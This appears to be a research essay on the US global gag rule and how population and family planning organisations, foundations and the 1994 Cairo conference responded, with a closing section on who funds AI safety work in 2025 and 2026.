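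Studies of individual countries found similar effects. In *Abortion and Modern Contraception Are Substitutes*, the economist Kelly Jones found that rural women in Ghana were more likely to have an abortion while the rule was in force, which she linked to a reduced supply of contraceptives. *Impact of the Trump Administration's Expanded Global Gag Rule Policy* (Sully, Shiferaw and colleagues, 2022) followed health facilities in Ethiopia from 2017 to 2020. After the rule took effect, the share that sent out mobile family planning teams fell by 13.1 percentage points, and the share that ran out of contraceptives rose by 6.1 points. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rule's effects from those of other events, such as the pandemic that began in 2020.

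The broadest and least certain study, *US Presidential Party switches are mirrored in global maternal mortality* (Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), covered 150 countries from 1985 to 2023. It estimated that a Republican presidency added about 45 maternal deaths per 100,000 births in heavily dependent countries, an increase of 10.5 per cent. That estimate reflects smaller budgets as well as the rule, since the study also found that American family planning aid was on average 48 per cent higher under Democratic presidents.

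Long-term trends could also explain the apparent rise in maternal deaths under the rule. The gap in maternal death rates between the two groups of countries shrank over the whole period from about 445 to about 120 per 100,000 births, and the years with the rule came, on average, about six years earlier than the years without it. If the gap had shrunk steadily for unrelated reasons, the rule would still have appeared to add about 54 deaths per 100,000 births. Bhalotra and colleagues did find that the gap shrank most visibly while the rule was lifted, which supports their interpretation, and their result held when they allowed for income and schooling. But the maternal death figures are partly modelled, which smooths short-term changes. The study's results on contraception were also weak. Comparing the two groups showed no clear fall in use, and only an analysis based on aid per person found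 one, of 0.66 percentage points for each dollar.

The rule therefore probably reduced contraceptive use and increased abortions in the African countries that relied most on American aid, though the exact figures are doubtful. This is the opposite of what its supporters wanted. The two African studies cover Bush's version of the rule, so they cannot show what Reagan's did.

### How much the movement lost

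The White House stopped listening to the population movement in 1984, but Congress and USAID kept listening. While the rule was still in force, Congress adopted a 1993 budget that provided $100 million more for family planning than USAID had proposed. In 1991 USAID sponsored a four-page guide to what the rule still allowed, written by Moore and Draper's old lobby group, the Population Crisis Committee.

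The movement's official rationale suffered more lasting damage. When Bush restored the rule in 2001, his press secretary said the president would keep population assistance at $425 million because voluntary family planning was "one of the best ways to prevent abortion". This gave a Republican president a reason to fund contraception that opponents of abortion could accept and that did not depend on slowing population growth.

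The funding loss was small and selective under Reagan but almost total 40 years later. Congress provided $607.5 million for family planning and reproductive health abroad in fiscal year 2026, and Trump signed the bill on 3 February. PAI's *The more things change the more they stay the same* (2026) noted that this was the sixteenth year in a row without a cut. In November, CNN's *The Trump administration is diverting billions in health funding* (2026) reported that the State Department planned to withhold or redirect about $605 million of that money. Tens of millions would go to the energy needs of American partners. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told a House committee in May 2025 that "we're not going to be in that business globally".

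Support in Congress had protected the programme's budget under Reagan, but it no longer ensured that the government would spend the money. Lawsuits over the aid cuts have so far brought little relief, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and the Center for Global Development expects this to give legislators more room to oversee how the administration spends aid (*If the New Congress Restores US Aid Levels*, 2026).

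## How the organisations adapted after 1984

IPPF lost its American grant early in 1985, and UNFPA received nothing from the United States between 1986 and 1992. Family Planning International Assistance (FPIA), the overseas division of the Planned Parenthood Federation of America, also refused the new abortion clauses, but it kept some of its US funding until 1990 because of a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service lists what the US government committed to each of the three, in millions of dollars.

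| Fiscal year | IPPF | FPIA | UNFPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 40.2 |
| 1985 | 0 | 13.9 | 36.0 |
| 1986 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 1988 | 0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 1990 | 0 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1993 | 13.2 | 0 | 14.5 |
| 1994 | 13.9 | 0 | 40.0 |

IPPF and UNFPA survived the gap in US funding and got their grants back, though inflation had made $40 million worth much less by 1994. FPIA never took USAID money again.

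### Signing the clauses

Signing the clauses had little effect on American organisations, because the rule did not restrict their own abortion work. It mostly affected their foreign partners, which had to stop performing or promoting abortions. The Population Council, the Pathfinder Fund and the Association for Voluntary Surgical Contraception (AVSC) protested against the clauses, signed them, and challenged them in court while still receiving grants. Family Health International also protested and signed, and in 1985 it received $8.7 million, more than the $6.4 million USAID had asked Congress for.

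AVSC kept its American funding this way for a long time. It began in 1937 as a New Jersey league that campaigned for a eugenic sterilisation law. Its founder wanted the state to sterilise people she judged unfit to be parents, and in 1948 board members who thought sterilisation should be voluntary pushed her out, according to the group, now called EngenderHealth. USAID first funded it in 1972, according to the online encyclopedia Bionity, and it became a leading promoter of sterilisation in poor countries.

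EngenderHealth was still receiving American government money in 2025, some 40 years after it signed. Its *One Year Later* says the group protected care in Guinea, Nigeria, Tanzania and Ethiopia after that money stopped, but this is a message to supporters and probably shows the outcome at its best. Compliance had kept the grants coming under presidents who wanted family planning without abortion, but it did not help under an administration that wanted to stop funding family planning abroad.

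### Refusing

IPPF gave up a large grant to protect a small part of its work. By its own estimate, it spent about $400,000 on abortion-related activities, or 0.77 per cent of its budget. For 1985 it had expected $11.5 million in cash and $5 million in contraceptives from USAID, together about a quarter of its budget. (The two percentages imply budgets of $52 million and $66 million, so the first figure probably excludes the American money.) USAID eventually delivered the contraceptives, which reduced the loss to about 17 per cent of the budget.

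IPPF's officials said they could not have signed even if they had wanted to. The federation's members were independent national associations, and its constitution barred the London headquarters from deciding what services they offered. This structure also limited the damage, because each association could decide for itself whether to sign. The 44 that signed could still receive American money through American charities, so IPPF's headquarters could hold to its principles without every member losing that money.

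IPPF's headquarters went without its USAID grant for eight years. If the grant had stayed at about $11.5 million a year, the headquarters would have received roughly $90 million over that period. USAID signed a new agreement with IPPF in August 1993, seven months after President Clinton lifted the rule, but by 1995 the grant had fallen to about $7 million a year.

American officials objected to UNFPA's work in China, saying that any support there "gives the appearance of condoning its practices". UNFPA refused to leave and lost its American contribution. Leaving might have saved the money, but the fund's opponents could have found another objection. When Congress again barred a contribution in 1999, after UNFPA had begun a new China programme, the Guttmacher Institute argued that China was more an excuse than a reason.

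Small organisations could seldom afford to refuse the abortion rule. When it returned under George W. Bush, PAI and the Center for Reproductive Rights investigated its effects in several countries. According to IFPA's *Bush's War on Women*, they found that groups that refused the rule had to close clinics and turn away thousands of women, who lost contraception and care during and after pregnancy. PAI, the Center and IFPA, which is IPPF's Irish member, all opposed the rule. But the finding agrees with the African research on contraceptive supply, which used different methods.

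Even less is known about the small groups that refused in the 1980s. SOS, a Brazilian group that USAID's administrator identified to Congress, had received its American money through the Pathfinder Fund. The Congressional Research Service does not say what happened to the group.

### Finding other donors

UNFPA's *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements* (1986 and 1988) show how it replaced the American money. The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The United States figures come from the Congressional Research Service and cover fiscal years, which begin three months earlier than calendar years.

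| Year | Total income | US contribution | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 138.6 | 40.2 | 137.2 |
| 1985 | 142.9 | 36.0 | 148.9 |
| 1986 | 140.0 | 0 | 132.1 |
| 1987 | 156.1 | 0 | 140.5 |

UNFPA's income barely fell in 1986, because contributions from other governments rose by about a third. The fund still cut its spending by 11 per cent that year. In 1985 it had spent more than it received, and its uncommitted money had fallen from $17.5 million to $7.6 million. Its auditors warned that this, together with uncertain income, would seriously affect the next year's programme. Its governing council allowed it to borrow up to $8 million from its reserve over two years, but the fund did not need the loan, and in 1987 it added $7 million to the reserve.

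Much of this recovery was luck, because European governments generally pledged in their own currencies and the dollar fell steeply after 1985. West Germany pledged 37.7 million marks for 1986, which UNFPA recorded as $15.1 million, and 39.1 million marks for 1988, by then worth $23.7 million. Its contribution rose by less than 4 per cent in marks but by 57 per cent in dollars. The auditors found that such exchange gains had added $10 million to UNFPA's income in 1987. The weaker dollar also bought less outside the United States, so the $156 million overstates what the fund could do.

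UNFPA still depended on a few donors. Japan, West Germany, the Netherlands and Norway supplied 62 per cent of the pledges for 1987, and Japan alone gave $36.2 million, almost exactly what the United States had given in 1985. Many poorer countries pledged only a few hundred or a few thousand dollars.

In the late 1990s UNFPA faced a shortfall of $79 million. Its director, Nafis Sadik, blamed part of it on weaker European currencies and Japan's financial problems, Inter Press Service reported. Conservatives in Congress were also cutting the American contribution again.

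The fund then recruited far more donors. UNFPA's *Resources and Management* (2004) reports that 149 countries contributed in 2003, compared with 69 in 1999. Regular income rose by 12.4 per cent in 2003, even though the Bush administration had recently withheld the American contribution again. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.N. Population Fund* (2010) notes that most of the money still came from a handful of governments, but the United States was no longer the largest donor. Until 1985 it had provided nearly a third of UNFPA's funds, according to PAI's *Why the United States should restore funding for UNFPA*. In 2009, with a sympathetic president in office, it was the fourth-largest donor and provided about 9.5 per cent of the regular budget.

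IPPF received some of its replacement money through UNFPA. In 1985 Japan paid $11.3 million and the Netherlands $1.1 million into a UNFPA account for IPPF, slightly more in total than the grant IPPF had lost. But UNFPA was already holding $5.3 million for IPPF when the year began, so governments had used this route before the American cut, and some of the 1985 money would probably have come anyway.

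Historians disagree about how much of the withdrawn American funding other donors replaced. Elkind found that neither governments nor foundations could make up for it. John Sharpless, in *World Population Growth, Family Planning, and American Foreign Policy*, thought that American allies had partly offset UNFPA's loss. UNFPA's accounts support Sharpless on the fund's income, but Elkind may be right about the whole field, which included small local groups that no foreign government knew.

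Foundations could not match the scale of government funding. The Ford Foundation's president announced a renewed interest in population in 1984, prompted by famines in Africa and the Mexico City conference, but Ford made its grants through other programmes and did not set up a new population programme until 1991. More recently, the Population Institute (2026) calculated that Americans could replace the $607.5 million that the government has stopped spending on family planning abroad by giving one extra cent for every $10 they now give to charity. The calculation shows that Americans could afford this, but not how to persuade millions of donors to choose this cause.

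### Congress and the courts

The Population Crisis Committee was a lobby group with no clinics at risk, and it concentrated on Congress. In 1985 the committee's Sharon Camp told senators that IPPF represented a worldwide network of national associations and was more than just one of USAID's many intermediaries.

Congress gave the movement much of what it wanted. It kept funding population assistance and set aside $46 million for UNFPA in 1985. According to PAI's *Once Upon a Time*, Congress also blocked concessions that Reagan's USAID had tried to make to religious conservatives on natural family planning, and restored rules on informed consent and referral. PAI, the committee's successor, may overstate what lobbying achieved. Another reason family planning projects continued much as before, according to Sharpless, was that career officials at USAID and the State Department still believed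 in slowing population growth.

Congress could not make the president fund a particular organisation. USAID held back $10 million of the $46 million for UNFPA in 1985, and from 1986 to 1992 the government withheld every contribution Congress approved. When Congress tried to require the funding in 1989, President George H. W. Bush vetoed the foreign aid bill and signed a new version only after Congress compromised.

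IPPF benefited from its supporters in Congress mainly after a new president took office. Because Congress had added $100 million to the 1993 family planning budget, USAID could resume IPPF's grant without taking money from organisations that had complied. If the budget had not grown, those organisations would have had a reason to resist IPPF's return.

FPIA's lawsuit delayed the loss of its funding. It received about $23 million over fiscal years 1988 to 1990 while the case continued, but the funding stopped after it lost the case. When Clinton lifted the rule, FPIA did not apply for new grants. Of the main organisations that had lost funding, only IPPF did.

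Before the rule, FPIA had received more from USAID than IPPF had, so the effect was considerable. The Congressional Research Service gives no reason for FPIA's decision. FPIA may have found other work during the two years without American money, or doubted that the new policy would last. That doubt would have been justified, because the rule returned in 2001.

### New names and new fields

After the 1994 Cairo conference discredited population targets, Zero Population Growth found that its name put people off. School administrators hesitated to host its teaching programme, journalists called less often, and members of Congress became harder to meet. Some people thought the group wanted a world without people. The organisation held focus groups with its members and renamed itself Population Connection in 2002 (Starkey 2017, *Whatever Happened to “ZPG?”*).

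Starkey, who wrote for the organisation, says that its mission never changed and that the new name "reopened doors". She gives no figures for meetings or press calls before and after the change, and an organisation that has paid for a new name has a strong incentive to believe it worked. Still, her account suggests that the old name had reduced the group's access, and a new one was cheap to try. The group still aims to stabilise the world's population. It kept the rights to its old name and uses that name for a circle of supporters who leave it money in their wills.

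The Population Crisis Committee had become Population Action International by the mid-1990s, when a notice headed *Population Action International (PAI)* announced its work under that name. Along with the word "crisis" it dropped the alarm of its early advertisements. It came to describe its aim as winning support for population programmes "grounded in individual rights", in a statement quoted in SourceWatch's *Population Action International*. The statement adds that the group accepts no government funds, which put it beyond the reach of the abortion rule. (It had been less strict in 1991, when USAID sponsored its guide to what the rule allowed.)

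PAI could operate on grants far too small to replace USAID's funding for clinics. The MacArthur Foundation's *Population Action International* page lists $23,000 in 1995 for media work at the Beijing women's conference and $35,000 in 1996 for a study of contraceptive choices. In 2002 the foundation gave PAI $200,000 over about two years to document the effects of the abortion rule, so PAI was able to raise money to study the policy that had cost IPPF funding.

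The Association for Voluntary Sterilization became AVSC in 1984, AVSC International in 1994 and EngenderHealth in 2001. The 1984 change was probably unrelated to that year's Mexico City conference, since the group had already changed its name four times. The group also added work on HIV and obstetric fistula, an injury caused by obstructed labour. EngenderHealth now calls the fear of population growth behind the family planning movement of the 1960s "racist and colonialist".

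The Population Council kept its name and moved into new subjects. A third of its research came to focus on HIV and AIDS, and the rest on reproductive health and a programme on poverty, youth and gender, according to The Washington Times' *Population Council*, a profile taken from Wikipedia. The Council also held the licence for the contraceptive implant Norplant, and later for Mirena, a hormonal intrauterine device.

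The AIDS epidemic was reason enough for both groups to take up HIV, and the move also reduced their exposure to the abortion rule. Until 2017 the rule applied only to family planning money, as KFF notes, so a foreign partner that refused to sign could still work on HIV with American funds. But broadening their work made the groups' purpose less distinct. An organisation that works on HIV, poverty and youth may thrive without doing much to slow population growth, the purpose for which Rockefeller founded the Council.

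### Why some organisations did better than others

The best explanation for how IPPF and UNFPA could manage without American money is that other governments also funded them. Each depended on the United States for between a sixth and a third of its budget, and already had these other donors when the cut came. FPIA probably had less alternative funding, because it was one division of an American charity whose supporters cared mainly about services in the United States. Having a few rich donors who disagreed with Washington mattered more than having many donors. Exchange rates, which UNFPA could not have planned on, also helped.

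An organisation's legal form determined which restrictions applied to it. An American charity could sign the clauses that bound private groups without giving up its own abortion work, while a foreign federation could not. UNFPA did not have to sign them, but under the Kemp-Kasten amendment the president could cut off all its American funding. Neither the clauses nor the amendment affected PAI, because it was a privately funded lobby. These advantages came from decisions made decades earlier for other reasons. Not all of them have lasted, because the 2026 rules also cover American charities and international organisations.

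The clinics that closed in the Bush years had patients, but they could not pay what the American government had been paying. Demand for family planning did help indirectly, because Japan and the European governments could see that programmes in poor countries were popular and growing. Allies in Congress protected the total budget, which helped the groups that signed. But IPPF and FPIA had the same allies, so this support does not explain why IPPF came back and FPIA did not.

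These conclusions rest on fewer than ten organisations, most of them large and well connected. A small association in Brazil or Kenya that lost its only grant in 1985 would have left few records, so this history probably makes refusal look safer than it was.

IPPF has again refused to accept the rule since it returned in 2025. IPPF's *The Global Gag Rule* reports an expected loss of more than $60 million. Other governments gave more as the United States withdrew in the 1980s, but they may be less able to help this time. IPPF reports that European governments are moving aid money into defence and border control. Contraceptive stocks have been dwindling at some of its member associations since January 2025.

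## How the movement's goals changed by the 1994 Cairo conference

Governments intended the Cairo Programme of Action to guide population policy for 20 years, yet the phrase "population problem" does not appear in it. Hodgson and Watkins (1997), in *Feminists and neo-Malthusians*, pointed out that the text did not treat population growth as the main cause of any problem and sought few demographic changes. (Neo-Malthusians are people who think excessive population is a major cause of poverty.)

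The Cairo Programme of Action still made the old argument for slower population growth in a few places. One paragraph said that slower growth had "bought more time" for countries to prepare for larger populations, which helped them reduce poverty and protect the environment. Another called ending discrimination against women a prerequisite for balancing population and resources, so a government that still wanted slower growth had a reason to start with women's rights.

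Hodgson and Watkins saw the agreement between population advocates and feminists as an exchange. Population advocates adopted women's equality as their strategy and agreed to add health services that would make their programmes several times more expensive. Feminists gained an ally and a promise of money for women's health, and in return gave only lukewarm support to slowing population growth.

### Earlier alliances

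Feminists and population advocates had worked together before. In 1915 the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger asked 50 prominent women to declare publicly that they believed in contraception and used it. They refused and told her to wait until women had the vote. American women won it in 1920, but the main women's organisations still kept their distance.

Sanger found allies among eugenicists instead. They had scientific prestige, and by the 1920s they wanted poor people to have contraception. She shared many of their views, and in 1926 she proposed a bonus or pension for "obviously unfit parents" who agreed to sterilisation. By 1940 one eugenicist thought the two movements "almost indistinguishable". By then professional men ran the birth control federation, which in 1942 replaced "birth control" in its name with "planned parenthood", a phrase about families rather than women. Meanwhile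 the public had come to associate eugenics with Nazi Germany. Sanger had gained support for legal contraception, but her movement's feminist purpose had faded.

The second alliance, in the 1950s, joined the foundations' demographers with the International Planned Parenthood Federation. The demographers received most of the money, and some of them disliked the federation's focus on women. In 1959 the demographer Dudley Kirk told federation members in New Delhi that India should rely on condoms and withdrawal, because methods for women needed costly medical services. But men showed little interest. Demographers came to hope that many women already wanted fewer children, since this gave them reason to think family planning programmes could work. No feminist movement was pressing them to take women's wishes seriously, and they had little interest in making women equal to men.

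From this history, Hodgson and Watkins concluded that a lasting alliance between movements needs shared goals, compatible beliefs and benefits for both sides. The Cairo alliance only partly met those conditions. Both sides wanted more women to have contraception and expected to gain from the alliance. But most population advocates valued a woman's choice partly because they expected her to choose a small family, while feminists thought she had a right to choose a large one.

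### Women's groups organise

Women's health advocates learned how to work at the UN through its conferences on women in 1975, 1980 and 1985. Elkind recounts that Carmen Barroso and other feminists got a statement on reproductive rights into the final document of the 1985 conference. Barroso later became the first director of the population programme at the MacArthur Foundation, which entered the field in about 1988 and supported the feminist position from the start. Ford opened its new programme in 1991 under José Barzelatto, a Chilean doctor who had long argued that women's health depended on their rights and status.

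The main American group was the International Women's Health Coalition (IWHC). In 1984 Anne Firth Murray of the Hewlett Foundation asked Joan Dunlop, John D. Rockefeller 3rd's former aide, to take over a declining national organisation and give it an international purpose. Dunlop accepted after Ford and Hewlett informally promised her substantial general funding. Adrienne Germain, who had helped her write Rockefeller's Bucharest speech, later left Ford to join her. MacArthur's first grant to the group was $1 million.

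The campaign for Cairo began after the UN's environment conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 alarmed women's health advocates. Some radical feminists there opposed all artificial contraception, as the Vatican did, while many environmentalists wanted birth rates to fall as fast as possible. The advocates had come unprepared for either position, and several from poor countries turned to IWHC for help. By September, IWHC had brought nearly two dozen women from five continents to London to draft a declaration on population policy. Dunlop said IWHC could "turn on a dime" because its grants were not tied to particular projects.

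In January 1994, IWHC and a Brazilian group, CEPIA, held a larger meeting in Rio. Ford gave $250,000 and MacArthur $120,000. Over five days, 215 women from 79 countries debated and agreed on a 21-point platform. The first seven points dealt with poverty, debt, trade and other aspects of development. The women also opposed Norplant, a Population Council implant for which the Rockefeller Foundation had funded research, because they considered it too risky.

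### Foundations open the UN's door

The platform would be of little use unless governments had to listen to it. Nafis Sadik, who headed both UNFPA and the Cairo conference, at first planned to hold the forum for private organisations at a different time and place from the conference. Barroso called a meeting of funders, women's groups and UNFPA to change her mind. Steven Sinding, an old friend of Sadik's who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's population programme, persuaded her to attend the meeting in person.

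Sadik agreed to hold the forum alongside the conference if the foundations paid for an extra member of her staff, which they did. She also held forums at the preparatory meetings, invited comments on drafts and urged governments to put activists on their delegations. Funders offered to pay the expenses of activists who got a place, so governments could add them at no cost. Sadik later estimated that about 100 delegations had included people from private organisations, and she credited them with getting governments to accept the text on unsafe abortion.

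Sinding had wanted access for family planning organisations too, but the women's groups were better organised and benefited more. Their caucus at the preparatory meetings grew to over 300 members, and its teams tracked each change to the draft and quickly proposed amendments. Sinding came to think the UN had lost control, because governments were negotiating with these organisations instead of with one another. Some observers called the result undemocratic, since the groups did not represent a majority of people. But many women in poor countries had no other way to reach their own governments.

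The women's health movement used much the same method as Rockefeller and William Draper had in the 1950s and 1960s. It had a few sympathetic foundations, people in influential jobs and a friend who could bring an official to a meeting. Unlike the earlier movement, it also had organised groups in dozens of countries that could press their own governments.

### Clinton and the Cairo conference

Bill Clinton's election in November 1992 gave the women's groups a sympathetic government in Washington. His administration created a population office in the State Department and held nearly a dozen town hall meetings before Cairo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Population Team Has Changed Jerseys in Last Decade* (1994). Timothy Wirth, who led the American delegation, recalled delegates telling him "Welcome back to humanity" when he presented the new policy at the UN in 1993.

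In 1984 the White House considered an adviser to an anti-abortion group for its delegation to that year's population conference. Ten years later, the American delegation to the last preparatory meeting before Cairo included the feminist politician Bella Abzug and staff of the Rockefeller Foundation, according to First Things. Jason Finkle, a specialist in population policy at the University of Michigan, told the Los Angeles Times that Reagan felt loyal to opponents of abortion, and Clinton to feminists and abortion-rights groups. He thought each president also agreed with his supporters.

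The Clinton administration overreached on abortion. In March 1994 the State Department told its embassies that access to safe, legal abortion was "a fundamental right of all women". Pope John Paul II spent the summer campaigning against the draft agreement, and all six American cardinals then in the country wrote to Clinton. On 25 August Vice President Al Gore denied that the United States wanted an international right to abortion.

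Delegates in Cairo spent five days deadlocked over abortion, the family and teenage sexuality. The Vatican and several Muslim and Latin American countries opposed the draft on these issues. Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, attacked it on the first day. The final text called unsafe abortion a public health concern and said abortion should be safe wherever it was "not against the law", but it created no right to abortion.

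Women's groups got most of the rest of their platform. Governments agreed to promote girls' education, act against domestic violence and early marriage, and remove discrimination from property and inheritance laws. However, some feminists from poor countries criticised the leaders of the women's movement, especially those who had joined government delegations, for not fighting harder over the development policies that had come first in the Rio platform.

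### How much of the change came from 1984

Much of the change was under way before the Reagan administration reversed American policy. Dunlop and staff at Ford had taken up the feminist case in the 1970s. At Bucharest, most population advocates had accepted people's right to decide freely how many children to have. Many thought this a practical way to promote contraception and answer charges of imperialism. Hodgson and Watkins argue that the advocates undermined their own cause, because if the right is absolute, no benefit to the country can justify a campaign to change a woman's decision.

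Feminist and population groups in the United States were also allied over abortion before 1984. Congress banned federal money for abortions in 1976, and feminist groups coordinated their lobbying with Planned Parenthood and Zero Population Growth.

The reversal probably brought these groups closer, because the Mexico City policy gave them a common opponent. Population advocates also lost official American support for their economic argument, so they had more need of a different one. Clinton could win credit with his supporters, at home and at the UN, just by rescinding the policy.

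There is little sign that the reversal shaped the substance of the Cairo agreement. Murray recruited Dunlop in the year of the Mexico City conference, but Murray's own reason was that population programmes were serving women badly, and she had been urging Hewlett to start a women's programme since 1983. The clearest trace of 1984 in the Cairo text is that governments again agreed that nobody should promote abortion as a method of family planning, which was a concession to abortion's opponents.

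Women's groups would therefore probably have organised for Cairo even if Reagan had left the policy alone. They might have achieved less against a population movement with stronger backing in Washington, but that movement had been losing support for other reasons too.

### What the foundations paid for

To find out how foundations influenced the women's health movement, Elkind collected the 8,103 population grants that Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Hewlett and Packard listed between 1990 and 2005. The grants were worth nearly $1.9 billion and went to 2,674 recipients. She coded each one by hand for more than 150 characteristics, including its subject and the activity it supported, and interviewed 23 former staff and leaders of the foundations. Earlier researchers had mostly classified the organisations that received money, but the same group might use one grant for research and another to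 send people to a UN meeting, so Elkind classified the grants instead.

From 1992 to 1994, Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller made 83 grants aimed directly at the Cairo conference, totalling $8.8 million, or about 7 per cent of the three foundations' population funding in those years. Ford provided $5.5 million, about 40 per cent of which went to IWHC and CEPIA. These two organizations used some of the money to help smaller groups attend, so their choices affected who spoke for the movement.

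Elkind concludes that the women's movement could not have succeeded at Cairo without the foundations, although she does not consider them its most important actors. She cannot prove this from the grants alone, because she did not study a similar campaign that lacked foundation money. Grant descriptions are brief, and recipients did not always spend the money exactly as described. Elkind had worked for the Global Fund for Women, which Murray founded, so she may have been sympathetic to the campaign. Her evidence about the meeting with Sadik is stronger, because Sadik, Barroso and Sinding gave matching accounts of it, and Sinding did not support the women's movement.

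Sinding's foundation was still trying to slow population growth. In 1992 he agreed to fund a meeting of the International Planned Parenthood Federation on condition that he could speak there. He proposed that governments drop their birth-rate targets and serve the estimated 120 million women in developing countries who wanted contraception but were not using it. Research suggested this would lower birth rates by more than the targets required. Feminists were unimpressed because he still treated family planning as the main remedy and women's other needs as secondary.

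Contraceptive technology was the Rockefeller Foundation's largest subject outside the Cairo campaign and featured in 45 per cent of its spending. Much of its Cairo money went to keeping governments' attention on population growth, including $500,000 for an independent commission that would send recommendations to the conference. But the foundation also helped feminist groups prepare for Cairo and gave money to one of the leading women's organisations. This support and Sinding's help in reaching Sadik made it a useful ally of the feminist movement, even though it was trying to contain that movement.

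The foundations remained divided after Cairo. The table shows how much each gave for population work from 1995 to 2000, and what share went to grants involving the movement's traditional subjects (family planning, demography or contraceptive technology).

| Foundation | Population grants | Share for traditional subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | $337.8 million | 4% |
| Packard | $280.2 million | 58% |
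| Hewlett | $119.2 million | 76% |
| MacArthur | $78.1 million | 19% |
| Rockefeller (to 1998) | $70.7 million | 67% |

Together the traditional subjects received at most $328 million, or 37 per cent of the total, and the true figure is somewhat lower because many of these grants also covered other subjects. The Packard Foundation supplied about half of this money. Its founder, David Packard, had hired a programme director who thought population advocates should not give way to the women's movement, and the foundation's assets tripled after Packard died in 1996.

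Even so, Packard's staff began to say "reproductive health" because grantees complained that the foundation supported only family planning. One staff member told Elkind that "in essence we meant mostly family planning and abortion work". A historian who relied on annual reports could easily overestimate how much the foundations' aims had changed.

The Rockefeller Foundation left the population field in 1999, after some 75 years. Its programme had survived changes of government for decades but ended under a new foundation president. Gordon Conway, who took over in 1998, doubted that population growth was still a serious problem, and the trustees supported him. Sinding and a colleague also blamed a vice president who disliked Sinding and his approach, but Elkind's account of the quarrel relies mainly on the departing staff.

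### Did the new alliance save the work?

Defenders of the Cairo agreement can argue that the old rationale was failing and that the women's movement supplied a better one. Women's health and choice were reasons to pay for contraception regardless of how population growth affected the economy, and governments that had rejected American birth-rate goals at Bucharest could accept those reasons.

Feminists also had the support of voters at home who cared about reproductive rights, a constituency that population advocates had lacked in 1984. The Los Angeles Times reported that spending on population aid rose by about $100 million a year under Clinton. By September 1994 the administration had set aside $585 million a year for family planning abroad and another $600 million for related work such as girls' education and maternal health.

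Many population advocates accepted the new approach on these terms. They agreed that healthier, better-educated women would probably have fewer children, but complained that this would take too long because a generation of young people would soon be having children of their own.

The agreement's critics thought it sacrificed the movement's original goal of slowing population growth. Finkle said after Cairo that he was "fearful that we've gotten away from the focus on population size and growth". Others, including the demographer John Caldwell, expected governments to pay for family planning only while they feared a catastrophe. The agreement also listed dozens of aims without ranking them, so a health minister with a small budget could claim to follow it while neglecting contraception.

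Cost made this objection more serious. In 1992 the Rockefeller Foundation estimated that spending on population work in developing countries was about $4.5 billion a year, and that $9 billion to $10 billion would meet the demand for contraception and closely related care by 2000. The draft for Cairo called for $17 billion a year by 2000. If donors did not provide the extra money, family planning would have to compete with the other items on the list. Hewlett's staff made this argument to their board in 2001. They endorsed the Cairo vision but recommended that the foundation keep its money for family planning, whose costs and methods were well known.

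American aid did fall. In 2001 George W. Bush promised to maintain it at $425 million, which was 27 per cent less than Clinton's $585 million, and more than a third less after inflation, if the two figures cover the same programmes. However, Republicans had won both houses of Congress two months after Cairo, and many of them opposed this aid whatever its rationale. The new alliance had won support for family planning in one party, but that party could do little once the other controlled the budget.

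Donors also had other reasons to lose interest. Elkind notes that international population assistance had begun to decline before Cairo. Falling birth rates had made the subject seem less urgent, and AIDS was taking a growing share of donors' attention and money. The critics correctly predicted that family planning would struggle for funds, but it might have struggled just as much under the old rationale.

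Family planning returned to prominence in July 2012, when the British government and the Gates Foundation held a summit in London. Donors and governments pledged about $2.6 billion to help another 120 million women and girls in the world's poorest countries use contraception by 2020. The organisers presented the effort as a matter of women's choices and health, much as the Cairo agreement had, and avoided talk of controlling population. But they also focused on a single service and set a numerical goal, as the critics of Cairo had wanted. By 2020 the number of users in those countries had risen by about 60 million, half the goal.

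## AI safety's access to government from 2025 to 2026

The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 72 per cent of the money that the main AI safety funders gave away in 2025. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The percentage comes from adding up the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers. The bulletin's figures, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

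| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and money that one funder passes to another may be counted twice. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general, so AI may receive less. Coefficient's share of the 2026 total is 54 per cent, partly because of the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them.

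Moskovitz also matters more than Coefficient's share suggests. He is funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is funding the rest. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Few new donors had arrived, even though AI had become far more prominent.

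The next large donors will probably be people who got rich from AI. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy, The Next Web reported. A tenth of that each year would be $37 billion, about 20 times what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Most of it could easily go to other causes. The Next Web also warned that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on their valuations.

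Some funders have taken precautions against this. When Coefficient invests in an AI company, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

The same donors pay for at least part of the field's policy work. Coefficient makes grants for AI policy, and in July it was hiring for US AI policy jobs in Washington. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Astralis has funded the European team of the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Manifund lists funders but not the budgets of the groups they support, so its figures cannot show how many policy groups would close if Coefficient stopped funding them.

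### Routes into companies and government

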